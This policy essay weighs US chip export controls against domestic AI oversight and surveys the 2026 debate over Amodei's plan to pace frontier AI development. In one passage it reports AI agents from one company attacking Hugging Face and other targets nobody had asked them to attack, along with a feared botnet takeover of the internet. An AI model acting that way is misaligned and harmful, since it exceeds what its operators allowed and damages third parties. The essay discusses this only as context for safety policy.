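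Within the model, supporters of the combination can best reply by pointing to compute used after training. Ball wanted to limit how widely China could use AI, and compared computing power with energy, since having more of it "almost never hurts". A country with few chips can run fewer AI systems even if its best model is excellent. This argument doesn't depend on using training compute to identify powerful models, so Ball could reject compute thresholds without contradicting himself. But it also meant he couldn't rely on the controls to stop China from building one dangerous model, and he accepted that they wouldn't.

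### Other grounds for the combination

The best defence of the combination is that the two policies have different aims. Chip controls are mainly meant to keep the United States ahead, so they succeed if China has much less AI, however capable both countries' models become. Domestic oversight is mainly meant to make the models themselves safe, and a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous whether it is two years ahead of its rivals or behind them.

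Someone who fears Chinese military power but not AI accidents or misuse can therefore support chip export controls without domestic compute oversight. That person can accept that compute identifies the most powerful American models but deny that those models need oversight. In January 2025 Ball thought models were not yet truly dangerous, but that judgement supports this position only while it remains true. By June 2026 the Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's reporting rule, was worried enough about hacking to restrict an American model.

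The US government also has different powers over American and Chinese companies. It can't inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou or demand its test results, but it can try to withhold chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant "controllable" factor that could let China catch up. At home, the government can examine models directly, and Trump's order of June 2026 takes this approach with classified hacking tests.

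This is a good argument for basing domestic oversight on something better than compute, but not for having no oversight. It also has a gap, because officials can test a model only once it exists, while a compute threshold can alert them before training begins.

Legal authority also explains some of the difference. The Commerce Department can already block chip exports, while Congress has passed no general law on AI development. That makes chip controls easier to impose, but not necessarily wiser. The line between foreign and domestic powers is also less firm than it seemed, because the department has used export controls to bar foreign nationals inside the United States from accessing Anthropic's models.

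Chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales, while domestic rules take up AI developers' time and money. Someone who supports only the chip controls may think the lost sales are justified but the burden on developers is not. This is a reasonable objection to making companies wait for approval, but a weak one to reporting requirements, which were a small burden on the few companies covered by Biden's order.

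### Who held which position

| | Light rules at home | Government oversight at home |
|---|---|---|
| Strong chip controls | Ball in January 2025, OpenAI in March 2025 | Anthropic |
| Looser chip exports | Sacks, Huang | The Trump administration in practice, in mid-2026 |

Anthropic has argued for both chip export controls and domestic oversight. In February 2026, Amodei met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat. Warren then announced a Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). In June, with his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

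These tests measure capabilities, so Anthropic doesn't rest its domestic proposals on compute alone. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also combines the two policies. It recommends more openness about automated AI research at home and a longer lead over China to allow more time to manage the risks.

Sacks and Huang wanted fewer limits on both chips and models. Sacks opposed the Diffusion Framework and preferred "permissionless innovation". Huang wanted to sell chips to China, and Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, counted him as a dissenter when other technology leaders called for slower development that September. Their position is consistent even if chips are important. Huang hoped to make China dependent on American chips, which would hardly work if chips were unimportant.

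Hardly anyone openly argued for combining oversight at home with looser controls on chip exports. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the export controls and traces them partly to "compute governance". But someone who objects to governing AI through chips is unlikely to want compute thresholds at home, whatever they think of other rules.

The Trump administration came close to this combination without arguing for it. By May 2026 it had approved exports of hundreds of thousands of H200s and similar chips to China, and in June it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. A supporter could defend both decisions by saying that dependence on American chips restrains China and that dangerous models need checks anywhere. But exported chips help Chinese companies build powerful models that American officials can't check before release.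 The administration tightened its chip controls again in November.

### Amodei's plan to slow down at home

On 12 September 2026 Amodei linked the two policies more closely in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Pacing allows training to continue, but it requires companies to take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so.

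Two developments had changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

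He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

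According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026), Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by as much time as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects might pull ahead. He therefore also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the use of foreign data centers. Rhodium Group likewise concluded from his premises that the United States can risk slowing down only if it also slows China.

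The condition is hard to meet. Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. In the simple model, if progress is fourfold each year, a two-year lead requires a 16-fold (4²) compute gap. Rhodium projected a gap that large only for 2030, and only if enforcement was strict and Chinese chip production grew slowly. The measured lead in 2026 was about two to nine months, less than even one extra year.

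But American restraint might also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, pointed out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse methods to steal. How long the United States can wait therefore depends less on the present gap than on how it would change if American companies slowed down, as tilmanr and Schaeffer argued. China would slow as well if its progress depends mainly on American models, but it would soon catch up if its progress is mainly homegrown.

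Parrack was more optimistic because he thought the important American advantage was in compute, not in months of lead time. An American laboratory with 3.5 times its Chinese rival's compute could match the rival's research with about 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety or for customers. He also doubted that pacing would cause much delay. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid some of these. His calculation assumes that the controls continue to limit Chinese compute and that American companies can protect their models from theft, which could erase much of the lead overnight.

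On 30 November, Amodei proposed principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic said it would voluntarily try a 14-day period. He still rejected a full pause and wanted to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls".

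He supported three chip bills proposed for the annual defence bill, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They are the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. He also opposed broad preemption and wanted federal law to let states adopt stronger safety rules in most areas. On preemption, he disagreed with both OpenAI's 2025 proposal and Sacks.

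### Objections to pacing

Trump quickly rejected the plan. He called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026). When reporters asked whether he would support slower development for safety, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins" (The News International, *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?*, 2026).

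That answer overlooks Amodei's condition that any slowdown stay within the American lead. But nobody can measure the lead exactly. If one test showed a nine-month lead when the true lead was two months, American companies that slowed down by nine months would end up seven months behind. Bauschard added that "lead" is itself unclear. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots and factories, and military power depends on all of these.

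Bauschard also thought a very large American lead could be dangerous. If Beijing believed that American companies were about to gain a decisive advantage, it might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development while it still could. Controls that give American companies more time to work on safety could therefore also increase the risk of war.

Chinese critics objected to combining cooperation with restrictions. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei was trying to widen the American lead while admitting that pacing AI development would eventually require China's cooperation.

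The complaint has some merit, because a country has little reason to accept limits that keep it behind, especially if the restrictions on it stay in place whatever it does. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agreed that China would reject any deal that left it permanently second. He wanted Washington to use the threat of throttling China's progress as leverage for a mutual deal. Washington could then bargain with the controls, whereas Amodei wanted to keep them in place during the negotiations.

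Amodei asked for too little, according to people more worried about AI than he is. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. He thought it should resume research only if China seemed determined to race, and then go as slowly as it could without losing.

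Lifland's group estimated that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and delay AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. The longer delay is within the eight-month lead that CAISI measured but exceeds the shortest estimates of that lead. Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one had explained what pacing would mean in practice. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they partly address that complaint.

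Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued that Amodei's plan requires someone to remain in charge of each model, which is impossible once anyone can download it. Chinese developers already led in open-weight models, and Alibaba's Qwen had three billion downloads in six months. Requiring a company to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would prevent it from publishing the weights, whereas inspections and tests need not.

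Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous but didn't want the industry to police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that was winning. A slowdown agreed among the leading companies could preserve Anthropic's position, and chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei's later call for legislation partly answers this objection, because a government agency would then have the power to block models.

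Some supporters of pacing want to bring compute rules back in another form. Amodei proposed blocking models that reach certain capabilities without better safeguards. Lifland preferred a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research, which officials could measure more easily than they could judge whether a model is safe. But a fixed cap, like a fixed training threshold, would weaken as methods improved. It would weaken more slowly only if it also delayed the discovery of those methods.
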